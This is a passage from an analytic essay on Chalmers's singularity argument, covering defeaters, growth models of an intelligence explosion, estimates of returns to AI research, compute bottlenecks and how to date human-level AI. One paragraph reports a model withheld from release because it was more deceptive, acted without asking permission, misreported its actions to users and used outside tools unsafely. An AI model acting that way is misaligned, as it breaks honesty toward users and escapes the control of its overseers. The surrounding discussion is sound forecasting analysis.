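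His own principle helps somewhat with the classification, because it requires circumstances to be only "reasonably" favourable. If each generation needs twice as much computing power as the last (an invented figure), ten doublings multiply the original requirement by about 1,000, and 49 multiply it by about 560 trillion. A world that supplies all of this is much more than reasonably favourable. It seems more natural to say that reasonable circumstances include the chips a healthy, growing industry could deliver, and that any need beyond that counts against the premise.

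The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen stretched the idea of a resource further in his commentary, suggesting that a lack of values might act as a resource limitation and slow an intelligence explosion until it levelled off. Chalmers answered that the only reason Heylighen gave was that values require a rich environment, which an AI could have. But if values can be a resource, so can good ideas, and one could easily describe diminishing returns as a shortage of good ideas. The critics' strongest structural objection would then be a defeater, which the argument already excludes, and Pigliucci's charge would be right after all.

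An estimate of speed based on the argument should therefore include in the generation time all the time research ordinarily takes, including the wait for chips and power. "Defeater" can then refer to outside interruptions, such as an embargo or the bombing of a chip factory. How tightly computing power limits research is an empirical question that researchers try to answer with growth models.

### Delay and prevention

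Chalmers defines a defeater in terms of prevention, but his first example is of a delay. A nuclear war, he writes, "might set back our technological capacity enormously". Survivors might rebuild their laboratories in 200 years and carry on. The example also fits the definition awkwardly because the war damages the capacity itself and not just its use. Chalmers doubts that active prevention would succeed indefinitely, which suggests that many motivational defeaters would be temporary.

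Only permanent prevention can defeat the claim that superintelligence will eventually arrive, because that claim has no deadline. If a claim does have a deadline, a delay that runs past it defeats the claim just as a permanent halt would. It therefore makes sense to count something as a defeater if it stops intelligent systems from using their capacity within the time the premise allows.

The faster the takeoff someone predicts, the more everyday events the words "absent defeaters" exclude. A one-year ban on AI research is probably not a defeater if "soon after" means within decades. It may be one if the phrase means within years, and it certainly is if the phrase means within days. Someone who expects AI++ within days of AI+, absent defeaters, has also set aside safety reviews and power cuts.

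A recent example is OpenAI's decision in September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the model was better than the company's earlier ones at completing difficult tasks without human help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that it was also more deceptive and more likely to go ahead with tasks without asking permission. It didn't always tell users truthfully which actions it had taken, and it sometimes turned to outside tools when this might be unsafe.

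The decision doesn't fit Chalmers's definition of a motivational defeater very well, even though OpenAI could have released the model and chose not to. OpenAI had already created the system and withheld only its release. A company can keep using an unreleased model in its own research, so cancelling a launch need not slow the creation of the next model. OpenAI cancelled this launch because it had not managed to make the model both more capable and reliable enough to release, which sounds more like a limit on what its researchers could do than a lack of desire to do it.

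The interruption was short. OpenAI had been releasing models "at breakneck speed" (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*), and GPT-6 Astra and two other models all came out that September. Zeff reported that the company would turn to improving the safety of future models, which it expected to be even more capable. One of these, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI #195*). The delay may not be the only one, since OpenAI also said that month in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

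A one-month delay is trivial for anyone who expects AI++ within decades, but if it recurred in every generation, it could decide whether the takeoff is rapid. Getting to AI++ within three years in steps of 10% requires a new generation about every three weeks. If each of the 49 generations lost one month to safety work, the takeoff would last about seven years instead of three, even though no single delay would count as preventing anything.

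### Joining the premises together

Chalmers's conclusion combines three premises, and each has its own "absent defeaters". Whether they combine safely depends on what the phrase means.

"Absent defeaters" may state a condition, in which case the extension premise means that if there is AI, and no defeater occurs on the way from AI to AI+, there will be AI+. Such premises combine by ordinary logic, but the conclusion then depends on all their conditions, so it holds only if no defeater occurs at any point between 2010 and AI++. This is far more demanding than the condition in any single premise. The amplification premise alone contains a condition for every generation, or 49 if each step is 10%.

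The phrase may instead mark a default, a claim about what normally happens. "Birds fly" is a default, and it remains true even though penguins don't fly. Logicians call such claims defeasible, and chaining them together is not generally valid. Penguins are birds, and birds normally fly, but it doesn't follow that penguins normally fly, because the second claim is about birds in general and penguins are an unusual kind of bird.

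Chalmers's argument avoids this particular failure because, by his definitions, every AI+ is also an AI. His claim that AI+ normally leads to AI++ therefore covers only worlds that contain AI, whereas the claim that birds normally fly covers many birds that aren't penguins. The probability of getting from AI to AI++ is the probability of getting from AI to AI+ multiplied by the probability of getting from AI+ to AI++.

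But the conclusion is less certain than any single step, because all three steps must be free of defeaters. Suppose, for illustration, that the premises are otherwise true and that each step has an 80% chance of being free of defeaters if the earlier steps succeeded. The chance that all three are is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. At 75% per step it falls to 42%, so the whole sequence would probably fail even though each step would probably succeed.

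These figures must be conditional on the earlier steps succeeding. If someone instead estimates an 80% chance for each of the three steps separately, the chance that all three succeed could be anywhere from 40% to 80%. It is 80% if the same circumstances would make all three fail, and 40% if no circumstances would make more than one fail.

The number of generations matters as well. With a 1% chance of a permanent defeater in each generation, the machines have about a 61% chance of completing all 49. With a 2% chance, this falls to 37%.

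### How the odds depend on duration

Some dangers, such as nuclear war, are more likely to occur over a longer period, whatever the machines are doing. The next table shows the chance that no defeater occurs during a transition, for three invented, constant yearly risks.

| Length of the transition | 0.1% risk per year | 1% risk per year | 3% risk per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 99.7% | 97% | 91% |
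| 10 years | 99% | 90% | 74% |
| 30 years | 97% | 74% | 40% |
| 100 years | 90% | 37% | 5% |
| 300 years | 74% | 5% | 0.01% |

In a three-year takeoff, "absent defeaters" is a minor qualification at any of these risks. Over 300 years, at a risk of 1% per year, it excludes outcomes with a combined probability of 95%. If the transition takes as long as Chalmers's generous time limits allow, a defeater is much more likely to occur first than in a three-year takeoff.

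However, Chalmers mentions that artificial systems might themselves cause disasters, and that danger may depend on how many new systems people build rather than on how many years pass. A rapid takeoff would go through as many generations as a slow one, with less time to notice problems.

The table also shows the chance of an uninterrupted transition, which equals the chance of AI++ only if every defeater is permanent. If each defeater instead delays the transition by ten years, then at a risk of 1% per year, a transition that needs 100 years of work is interrupted once on average and takes about 110 years. A slow route to AI++, which permanent defeaters would make unlikely, is therefore only delayed by temporary ones.

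The philosopher Jesse Prinz argued that we should expect a permanent defeater. In Chalmers's summary, Prinz started from Nick Bostrom's simulation argument, which is about the possibility that advanced beings run simulated worlds with people in them. If a singularity is likely, Prinz reasoned, one has probably happened already, and we are probably simulated beings whose creators are superintelligent. Those creators would probably destroy us before we reached AI++ and became a threat to them. On this reasoning, the more likely superintelligence is in general, the more likely it is that something will stop us from creating it.

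Chalmers had some sympathy with Bostrom's argument but not with Prinz's use of it. He suggested that superintelligent beings would run millions of simulations at once and collect the statistics afterwards, as scientists leave programs running overnight. Most simulated worlds would then go unwatched, and their creators could probably find ways to stop unwatched worlds from doing any harm, so the creators would have little reason to destroy us.

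Prinz also worried that disease, environmental destruction or weapons might wipe out humanity before a singularity. Chalmers answered "Perhaps so, perhaps not" and said he was "happy enough with the limited conclusion" that there will be a singularity absent defeaters.

That reply is consistent, because Chalmers had never claimed more, but it concedes most of what Prinz wanted. Even if all three premises are certainly true, the probability of AI++ is only the probability that nothing permanently prevents it, and the argument provides no evidence about how likely that is. Chalmers could concede this because he thought even a small probability justified attention. If there is a 1% chance of a singularity in the next century, he wrote, at least a hundred people should be thinking hard about it now.

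## Growth models and the conditions for a rapid takeoff

The argument from AI to AI++ needs a figure for generation time, which usually comes from a growth model, an equation for how fast machines improve at each level they reach. Small changes to the equation can turn a two-year takeoff into one that takes two centuries.

### Linear, exponential and hyperbolic growth

A quantity grows linearly if it gains the same amount every year, and exponentially if it gains the same percentage. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage rises with the quantity, so each doubling takes less time than the last, and the quantity passes every finite level before some fixed date. In every row of the table, the quantity doubles in its first two years.

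| Growth | Second doubling takes | Hundredfold after | Thousandfold after |
|---|---|---|---|
| linear | 4 years | 198 years | 1,998 years |
| exponential | 2 years | 13 years | 20 years |
| hyperbolic | 1 year | 3.96 years | 3.996 years |

The hyperbolic row is a smooth version of Solomonoff's speed explosion, which also ends after four years.

Exponential growth can be slow. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad points out that at 2% a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold. Even if it doubled every two years, that would take 20 years. Most people who model an intelligence explosion therefore assume hyperbolic growth. Thorstad considers this an extremely strong assumption, because hyperbolic growth has to be sustained as well as start. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a hyperbolic model from 1960 predicted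 it would become infinite by 2026. But growth slowed, and in 2019 the United Nations projected that population would level off at around 11 billion.

### Bostrom's equation

The equation behind Bostrom's forecast of a fast or moderate takeoff is:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the design effort that goes into improving a system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is the effort required to gain one more unit of intelligence. If a system contributes to its own design in proportion to its intelligence, and recalcitrance stays constant, its intelligence grows exponentially. Bostrom gets hyperbolic growth by assuming instead that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, so that a system twice as intelligent needs half as much effort for each further unit.

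By Thorstad's account of this model, intelligence takes 7.5 months to double and 17.9 months to reach a thousand times its starting level, and it becomes infinite at 18 months. A simple hyperbola that reached infinity at 18 months would double at nine months, not 7.5. The figures do fit if human designers keep working alongside the machine. Write I for the machine's intelligence, dI/dt for the rate at which it changes, and c for the constant effort of everyone else:

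dI/dt = I × (c + I)

Suppose that the outsiders alone would double the machine's intelligence every 18 months. From the time the machine contributes as much as they do, its intelligence takes 7.5 months to double and 18 months to reach infinity.

The assumption about recalcitrance matters a great deal. In the next table, intelligence again starts out growing at a rate that would double it in nine months, and only the later behavior of recalcitrance differs.

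| As intelligence rises, recalcitrance | Time to double | Time to grow a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|
| falls in proportion | 7.5 months | 18 months |
| stays constant | 10.5 months | 8.5 years |
| rises in proportion | 15 months | 206 years |

Somebody who watched only the first doubling would have little idea which of these futures was coming.

Bostrom gives several reasons to expect low recalcitrance. Engineers could simplify the first brain emulation, train systems on far more data or run them on better hardware. Thorstad accepts that all this may happen but sees no reason to think the gains would last long enough to produce superintelligence. Bostrom also suggests that a single software insight might be enough, or that machines might improve quickly once their general reasoning was good enough to apply to their own design. Thorstad replies that these suggestions just restate the hypothesis.

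Bostrom's historical evidence is Moore's law. He asks readers to suppose that a system's capacity doubles every 18 months under roughly constant effort, which would mean that recalcitrance falls exactly as his model requires. But Thorstad cites the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, so keeping up the pace took about eighteen times the effort.

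This weakens Bostrom's argument less than it seems to, because recalcitrance is the effort per unit gained, not per doubling. At a doubling every two years, transistor counts rose about three-millionfold over those 43 years while research effort rose eighteenfold, so the effort per added transistor fell by a factor of more than 100,000. If intelligence were proportional to the number of transistors, recalcitrance would have fallen nearly as fast as Bostrom assumed, and his equation would still give hyperbolic growth.

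Thorstad's objection therefore depends on his other claim, that intelligence grows much more slowly than hardware. The best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, and he finds it implausible that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He also cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction.

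The chess result partly reflects the choice of scale. Ord (2026) notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength, is logarithmic. If a program's Elo rating rises linearly, its odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially. Nobody has shown which scale measures intelligence. A model of takeoff would be easier to defend if it measured how much research the machines can do.

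### The research model

Economists have a standard model of research, which Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to explain economic growth. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, apply it to AI systems that have taken over AI research. In its basic form it is:

dS/dt = g × L^λ × S^(1−β)

- S is the level of software. It doubles when the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, or when some other improvement is worth as much as that.
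- dS/dt is the rate at which software improves.
- L is the amount of research effort.
- λ (lambda) measures how well effort adds up when many researchers work at once. If λ is 1, twice as many make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.5, they are only 1.4 times as fast, because they duplicate each other's work.
- β (beta) measures how quickly improvements get harder to find as software gets better.
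- g is a constant that sets the starting speed.

Once AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computers, better software means proportionately more researchers. L is then proportional to S, and the equation becomes:

dS/dt = g × S^(1+λ−β)

Dividing by S gives the percentage growth rate, g × S^(λ−β). The ratio λ/β, called the returns to research or r, is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. The growth rate rises over time if r is above 1, meaning λ is larger than β, and falls if r is below 1.

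The time software takes to improve a hundredfold is (100^(β−λ) − 1) ÷ (g × (β−λ)), or ln(100) ÷ g if β equals λ. In the table, λ is 1 and software starts at a pace that would double it in a year.

| r | Time to a hundredfold gain | Time per doubling at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.6 years | 5 weeks |
| 1 | 6.6 years | 1 year |
| 2/3 | 26 years | 10 years |
| 1/2 | 143 years | 100 years |

Software eventually passes every level in all of these cases, even when r is 1/2. If some level of software would amount to AI++, the model therefore implies that AI++ will arrive, but it could take centuries.

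S does not measure intelligence, however. Ord calls the result of such a model an efficiency explosion, or a labour explosion, because it concerns how much research the machines can do. He thinks it gives something like a lower bound, because the machines could also work on becoming more intelligent. But he doubts that even unlimited computing power would make present systems good at every intellectual task, since much recent progress has come from training on tasks whose answers a computer can check.

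### Thorstad's objections and the model

Thorstad gives five reasons to doubt that machine intelligence will grow explosively. One is the claim about intelligence and hardware, which the research model avoids by measuring research instead. Another is that sustained hyperbolic growth is an extraordinary claim and so needs extraordinary evidence.

Accelerating growth has a precedent in human population. The economist Michael Kremer, whose work Ord describes, found that over the last million years the population's percentage growth rate was roughly proportional to its size, which makes the growth hyperbolic. But population growth slowed in the twentieth century, so while the record gives some reason to take hyperbolic growth seriously, it gives equally good reason to expect it to end.

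The reason most relevant to r is that good ideas get harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. American regulators approved over forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one per billion in the 2000s. In developed countries, spending on agricultural research rose by more than 60% between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%. He adds that replacing human researchers with machines wouldn't help, because the problems themselves get harder.

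All of this can be true while progress accelerates. In the research model, ideas get harder to find whenever β is above zero, including when r is 2. Suppose λ is 1 and β is 0.5. After software doubles, the next doubling takes 1.4 times as much work, but there are now twice as many researchers, so it takes about 70% as long. If β is 2, the next doubling takes four times as much work and twice as long. Declining research productivity in medicine or farming shows that β is above zero in those fields, but the number of researchers there did not double every time a drug or a crop improved.

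The number of transistors on a chip, for example, doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled about four times, which makes r roughly 5. Thorstad correctly cites transistors as a prime case of declining research productivity, but progress would still have accelerated if better chips had produced proportionately more chip researchers.

His argument about bottlenecks is harder to answer. An algorithm or research programme can run no faster than its slowest part allows. If nine-tenths of the work becomes instantaneous and the rest takes as long as before, the whole becomes only ten times faster. That would still shorten a thirty-year transition to three years. So even a severe bottleneck can allow a rapid takeoff, depending on how long the work would otherwise have taken.

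His remaining reason is physical constraints. Transistors are now only about ten atoms across, they overheat if engineers pack them too closely, and a new chip factory costs billions. These facts count against an intelligence explosion that needs better hardware. They count less against an explosion that comes from better software on existing chips, though software must have limits too.

Thorstad also disputes the proportionality thesis. Chalmers supports it by comparing Turing with an average person. Thorstad objects that this comparison shows at most that returns were high when computing had just begun and nobody had yet found the easy improvements, not that they stay high over many rounds. Thorstad adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers, so the example doesn't connect intelligence with design ability as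 the thesis requires.

In the research model, the first of these criticisms is that r may fall as software improves. Someone who expects a long explosion has to show that r, even if it is high today, will stay high enough all the way to AI++.

### Generation time and infinity

The research model assumes that improvement is continuous, so every small gain in software immediately speeds up the search for the next. Real AI systems improve in steps, because developers have to design, train and deploy each one before it can help build the next. Ord shows how much difference this makes.

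If some measure of ability, A, starts at 1 and grows according to dA/dt = A², with time in years, it reaches infinity after exactly one year. If ability instead increases by A² only at the end of each yearly generation, it goes from 1 to 2, then 6, 42 and 1,806. This is faster than any exponential, but ability is still finite at every finite date.

Ord proves that in a stepwise process, ability reaches infinity by a finite date only if two conditions hold. Ability must grow without limit over the generations, and generation time must shrink towards zero so quickly that infinitely many generations fit into a finite time. Halving the time with each generation is fast enough, but having the nth generation take 1/n of a year is not. No amount of growth per generation can make up for generation times that shrink too slowly. If there is any minimum generation time, ability can't reach infinity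 by a finite date.

Ord thinks there is very likely a minimum length for each generation. Some loops are short. An AI system can rewrite the software tools around itself in seconds, for example, but this improves only a small part of the system and probably soon runs out of gains. Better training methods take months to develop, and a successor to the most advanced chip-making machines might take decades. Ord therefore expects ability to grow at an increasing rate while machines replace people and generations get shorter, then to settle into faster exponential growth, and finally to level off.

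A rapid takeoff doesn't require ability to reach infinity, though. In the example with yearly steps, ability grows more than a hundredfold in four years, and would do so in two if each generation took six months. Ord gives the example of a system that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. By his formula for this pattern, it improves a hundredfold in just under ten months but never reaches infinity. Research that ran ten times faster, with no further acceleration, would make a decade's progress each year.

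### Estimates of the returns to research

In a paper for the research group Forethought, Davidson and Houlden ask what would happen after a company deployed AI systems that could replace each of its researchers with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. They assume that the company's computers stay the same and that nobody pauses the work to check that it is safe.

They estimate r in stages, starting from a figure by the research group Epoch AI for computer vision, the field that teaches computers to recognise images.

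| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's estimate: training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times per doubling of researchers | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable models (× 2) | 2.8 |
| Methods applied after the main training, such as fine-tuning, bring further gains (× 1.45) | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger machines, on which new easy gains might be waiting (× 9/16) | 1.7 |
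| Returns get worse as software approaches its limits (− 0.5, by 2030) | 1.2 |

Their range runs from 0.4 to 3.6, a factor of three on either side of the median of 1.2. They put the chance that progress initially accelerates at about 60%. This follows from the range, because a distribution spread evenly over it on a logarithmic scale has 58% of its weight above 1.

The estimate depends more on the adjustments than on the data. Without the two upward adjustments, it would be about 0.4, the bottom of the range, where progress slows sharply. The factor of 2 is a judgement between small machine-learning experiments, which suggest 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggest 2.5. Adjusting upwards is well justified, since better training clearly does produce more capable models. But the adjustments move the estimate from 1.4 to 4 and then down to 1.2, so it can't settle whether the true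 value is above or below 1.

A rapid takeoff may not require progress to keep accelerating. Davidson and Houlden estimate that software would improve 2 to 32 times faster as soon as the new systems started work, with a median of 8. They base this on several methods, including a survey of five AI researchers. They assume software has been doubling every three months, so at the median it would start doubling about every 11 days.

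Their version of the model adds a parameter, α (alpha), for how much research output depends on thinking rather than on computing power for experiments. The product λα replaces λ in the equation, so r becomes λα/β. With their median values of 0.5 for α and 0.6 for λ, the product is 0.3, and progress speeds up or slows down much more gradually. At r = 1.2, each doubling takes only about 3% less time than the one before.

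The next table uses these values, with a first doubling time of 11 days and no limit on software improvement. At the recent pace, a hundredfold gain would take 20 months and a millionfold gain would take five years.

| r | Hundredfold gain | Millionfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 months | 3 months |
| 1 | 2.5 months | 7.5 months |
| 2/3 | 3.6 months | 2 years |
| 1/2 | 5.4 months | 9 years |

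So whether r is above or below 1 determines whether progress speeds up or slows down, but not whether takeoff is rapid. If software starts out improving quickly, it could improve a great deal in a year or two even with r well below 1. At the slow initial pace in the earlier table, a hundredfold gain takes 2.6 years even when r is 2. The value of r also matters more for larger gains, since the times in the table's rows differ by a factor of three for a hundredfold gain and by a factor of about 35 for a millionfold gain.

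Davidson and Houlden include a ceiling. They guess that software could become between a million and ten thousand trillion times more efficient before reaching its limits, and they assume that r falls steadily to zero as it approaches them. From a median starting value of 1.2, r drops below 1 a sixth of the way to the limits, so progress accelerates only at the beginning.

Their simulations give about a 60% chance of at least three years of AI progress, measured at the recent overall rate, within one year, and about a 20% chance of at least ten. They think thirty years of progress in one year is out of reach without a completely new approach to AI. Assuming that AI improves gradually up to full automation, or that some of the gains go toward shortening training runs, doesn't change these results much.

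Whether that amounts to a rapid takeoff depends on the distance to AI++. Davidson and Houlden illustrate what six years of progress might achieve. A company with 30,000 AI researchers at the level of top human experts would end up with 30 million, each ahead of the top expert by about three times the gap between that expert and a median one. These systems would clearly be AI+, but they might still be far from AI++, because three times the gap between two professional researchers is surely much less than the gap between a mouse and Einstein. The model gives good reason to expect AI+ quickly once AI could do all of AI research, but much weaker reason to expect AI++ within a few years.

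*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* describes its model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and the distance to the limits of software as a massive uncertainty. In the LessWrong discussion, one of its authors conceded that the range for this distance should have been much wider, which would assign more probability to really dramatic explosions. The limits could also be lower than the paper assumes. The simulations also assume that AI progress follows smooth trends, so they leave out the possibility that present methods stop working soon after automation.

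### The strength of the feedback today

Full automation is a hypothetical starting point, but AI systems already help with AI research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether that help is already enough to make progress accelerate without growth in the number of researchers or computers.

They multiply three numbers, and progress accelerates if the product is above 1:

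- the returns to research, which they put at about 1, because algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year while research inputs have also tripled each year;
- the response of AI capabilities to better algorithms, which they put at about 6.5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks;
- the response of research effort to better AI, which nobody has measured well.

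For the product to exceed 1, each extra point on the index must raise research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8, a model from the AI company Anthropic, scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7. So the condition would hold at Anthropic if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research more than about 15% more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure from a survey in the documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model. Anthropic staff reported in the survey that using Claude made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues spread this gain over the 16 points between Opus 4.8 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI's benefits to engineers were still uncertain. This gives about 9% per point. Since they think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, they conclude that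 AI progress is not yet sustaining its own acceleration.

This conclusion is fragile. The 9% is an average over the whole period, and they believe the benefit per point has been rising. If the entire fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, the gain would be about 19% per point, above the threshold. The threshold also depends on the speed of algorithmic progress, for which they list several estimates. The table varies only that speed and keeps their other numbers.

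| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Source of the estimate | Productivity gain required per point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | Hans Gundlach and colleagues, for the largest models | 18% |
| 3 times | Anson Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | Parker Whitfill and colleagues | 13% |
| 10 times | Anson Ho, 2026 | 7% |

At tenfold growth a year, a benefit of 9% per point would be enough. But research inputs may now be growing faster than threefold a year, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

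Crossing this threshold would not by itself show that a rapid takeoff had begun, since a product of 1.01 would mean that progress was speeding up only very slightly. The threshold also differs in kind from any in Chalmers's argument. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) puts the start of self-amplifying progress at the point where gains in research productivity outweigh the growing difficulty, not at a particular level of intelligence. AI systems could therefore cross the threshold before they are AI by Chalmers's definition, or reach AI+ without crossing it.

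Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from the broad ones that matter in the rest of the economy. Machines improve most easily at tasks where a computer can check the result, so they might rapidly get better at optimising AI software while progressing much more slowly in work that is harder to check. AI++ requires great superiority across the board, so faster progress in algorithms alone wouldn't produce it, unless some discovery made the machines better at learning everything else.

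### Computing power as a bottleneck

AI researchers test ideas by running experiments, which take a lot of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues report an estimate by Josh You that OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing in 2024 on work other than the final training of its products. If a company could suddenly do 900 times as much thinking but had no more computers, many of its new researchers might have to wait to run experiments.

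Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Davidson and Houlden set it at 1 for thinking and experiments. At that value, if the two inputs have equal weight, 900 times as much thinking multiplies research input by 30, before any allowance for duplicated work. If the elasticity is 0.5 instead, the same increase doesn't quite double research input, and no amount of thinking could. The case for a software explosion depends almost entirely on which value is closer to the truth.

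Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate the elasticity from how AI companies' use of researchers and computers varied with their relative prices. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive and suggest a more direct test, in which a company would give its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power. They admit this would be expensive. A cheaper alternative would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computers, or both.

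Interviews for the *AI 2027* forecast, which Davidson and Houlden cite, suggest a weaker bottleneck. AI researchers thought that with a tenth of the computing power they would make progress 40% more slowly. If thinking and experiments counted equally, progress would slow by 68% at an elasticity of 1 and by 82% at an elasticity of 0.5. But the researchers were guessing about a loss of computing power, which they could respond to by dropping their least useful experiments. Their guesses are weak evidence about what happens when thinking becomes 900 times more plentiful and every worthwhile small experiment has already been run.

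The gains from better algorithms may also depend on computing power. Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithmic progress has helped large models much more than small ones. In the extreme case, a better algorithm would be useless until somebody built a larger computer to run it, and an intelligence explosion on fixed hardware would soon stop. Cunningham and colleagues suggest another explanation for the finding: researchers looked for algorithms suited to large machines because they expected to have them. If hardware stopped growing, researchers might look for and find different algorithms, which could let the explosion continue.

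More capable AI can also bring in revenue and investment to pay for more computers. This feedback loop could remove the bottleneck, but Cunningham and colleagues expect it to be slower than the software loop because it requires chip factories and power stations.

AI companies hold most of the missing numbers. There are no public figures on how much of their research budgets goes to running AI systems as researchers, and few on how much they spend on data. Ord warns that even good measurements over a limited period could neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, because weak returns at one stage can be followed by strong ones later. He suggests that governments might require the leading companies to report their generation times, including how long each main stage of training takes.

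## What the record of AI progress shows about the intervals

To measure how soon AI+ follows AI, we need to know when AI arrived. Chalmers defined AI as a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, which suggests that its arrival has a specific date. By the end of 2026, one could argue that AI had arrived some time ago, that it hadn't arrived yet, or that AI+ had already arrived in some subjects.

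### Dating AI and AI+

On 23 November 2026 Anthropic released an AI-written proof that VP ≠ VNP, and OpenAI released another later the same day. The proofs establish that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent, a number defined for any square table of numbers, grows faster than any polynomial as the table gets larger. Since the late 1970s computer scientists had regarded the problem as an easier one to tackle before P ≠ NP, the most famous open question in their field.

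*I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) reported these proofs and a new algorithm for finding the cheapest way to connect a network, a problem Aaronson's wife had once spent about two years on. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came up with the main ideas, and the human authors checked and simplified them. A few days earlier, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) described a dinner at which someone asked Aaronson whether an AI proof of that hypothesis was still several years away, and he heard about the proof the next morning.

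In the same month, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The exam has 136 groups of four closely related questions. The five best models got 96% to 98% of the questions right on single tries. Kelly and colleagues also estimated how often a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each, which takes sixteen correct answers. The same five models averaged 86% on this measure. GPT-6.2 Astra, the model behind an algorithm that had eluded people for decades, scored highest at 92%, which means it would still make at least one mistake in about one group in thirteen.

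These results don't place Astra below an average human. People who tried one question from each group with pen and paper got 91% right, and twelve of the 18 models did better than that on single tries. The comparison is rough because the exam kept only questions that at least three of four people had solved and at least one model had got wrong. Nobody asked people for sixteen answers. A person with a 91% chance on each of sixteen independent questions would get them all right only about one time in five, but the real rate would probably be higher because someone who can count mugs once can usually count them again.

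People and models also find different things hard. In a larger set of candidate questions, people did worst on mathematics and step-by-step procedures and best on reading pictures, while models did best on mathematics and worst on reading pictures. A single number for intelligence has to average over these differences, and Chalmers's definitions don't include a method for doing so.

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI models tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, including graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards they apply to people. The best two models scored 65% on average. AI might therefore not have arrived yet if we judge by office work, even though AI+ might date to 2026 if we judge by theorems.

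Whether a level requires every ability or only one affects the interval between AI and AI+ as well as its starting date. Suppose, with invented dates, that machines match the average person at mathematics in 2022 and at perception in 2028, and match the best person at mathematics in 2026 and at perception in 2036. If a level requires every ability, AI arrives in 2028 and AI+ eight years later. If one ability is enough, AI arrives in 2022 and AI+ four years later. Requiring every ability for AI but only one for AI+ would date AI+ two years before AI.

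Uneven abilities could also make the interval from AI to AI+ very short without any system having improved another. By the time a machine's weakest ability reaches the human average, most of its other abilities may exceed those of any human. If AI+ requires only superiority on balance, it would then arrive at the same moment as AI. This would satisfy the extension premise on the strictest reading of "soon after", but it would give no reason to expect a quick step from AI+ to AI++.

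### Crossing the human range in single domains

It is easier to date progress in a specific capacity than in intelligence generally. AI Impacts has timed how long machines took to cross the human range at several tasks, including chess (*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*, 2020), Go (*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, 2020) and StarCraft (*Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, 2020). AI Impacts (2020) also gives a figure for ImageNet, a test of recognising what is in a photograph.

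| Task | Start of the interval | End of the interval | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | human beginner | superhuman | about 49 years |
| Go | human beginner | superhuman | over 30 years |
| StarCraft | human beginner | high professional | about 21 years |
| ImageNet | untrained human | trained human | 3 years |

The starting points of the intervals are uncertain. A beginner at Go is not quite an average person, since most people have never played. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, an independent project that grew out of a question from AI Impacts, found that researchers had tested some programs only against experts, so nobody recorded when those programs passed the average. The earliest StarCraft program in that record, the game's built-in computer opponent, could see information that a human player can't.

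The intervals seem to get shorter for tasks that researchers took up later. Crossings may well be speeding up, but the list would show this pattern even if they weren't, because it leaves out crossings that aren't finished yet. A game released in 1998, such as StarCraft, could appear on a list from 2020 only if its crossing took 22 years or less.

In all of these cases, people made the improvements. A chess program can't design chess programs, so the 49 years measure how long human programmers needed, with the computers they had, to get from one end of the human range to the other. That interval is not evidence for or against conclusion 4, rapid takeoff, which depends on what happens once machines do the design work. It fits fairly well with Chalmers's "within decades" for the step from AI to AI+, if people have to do that work.

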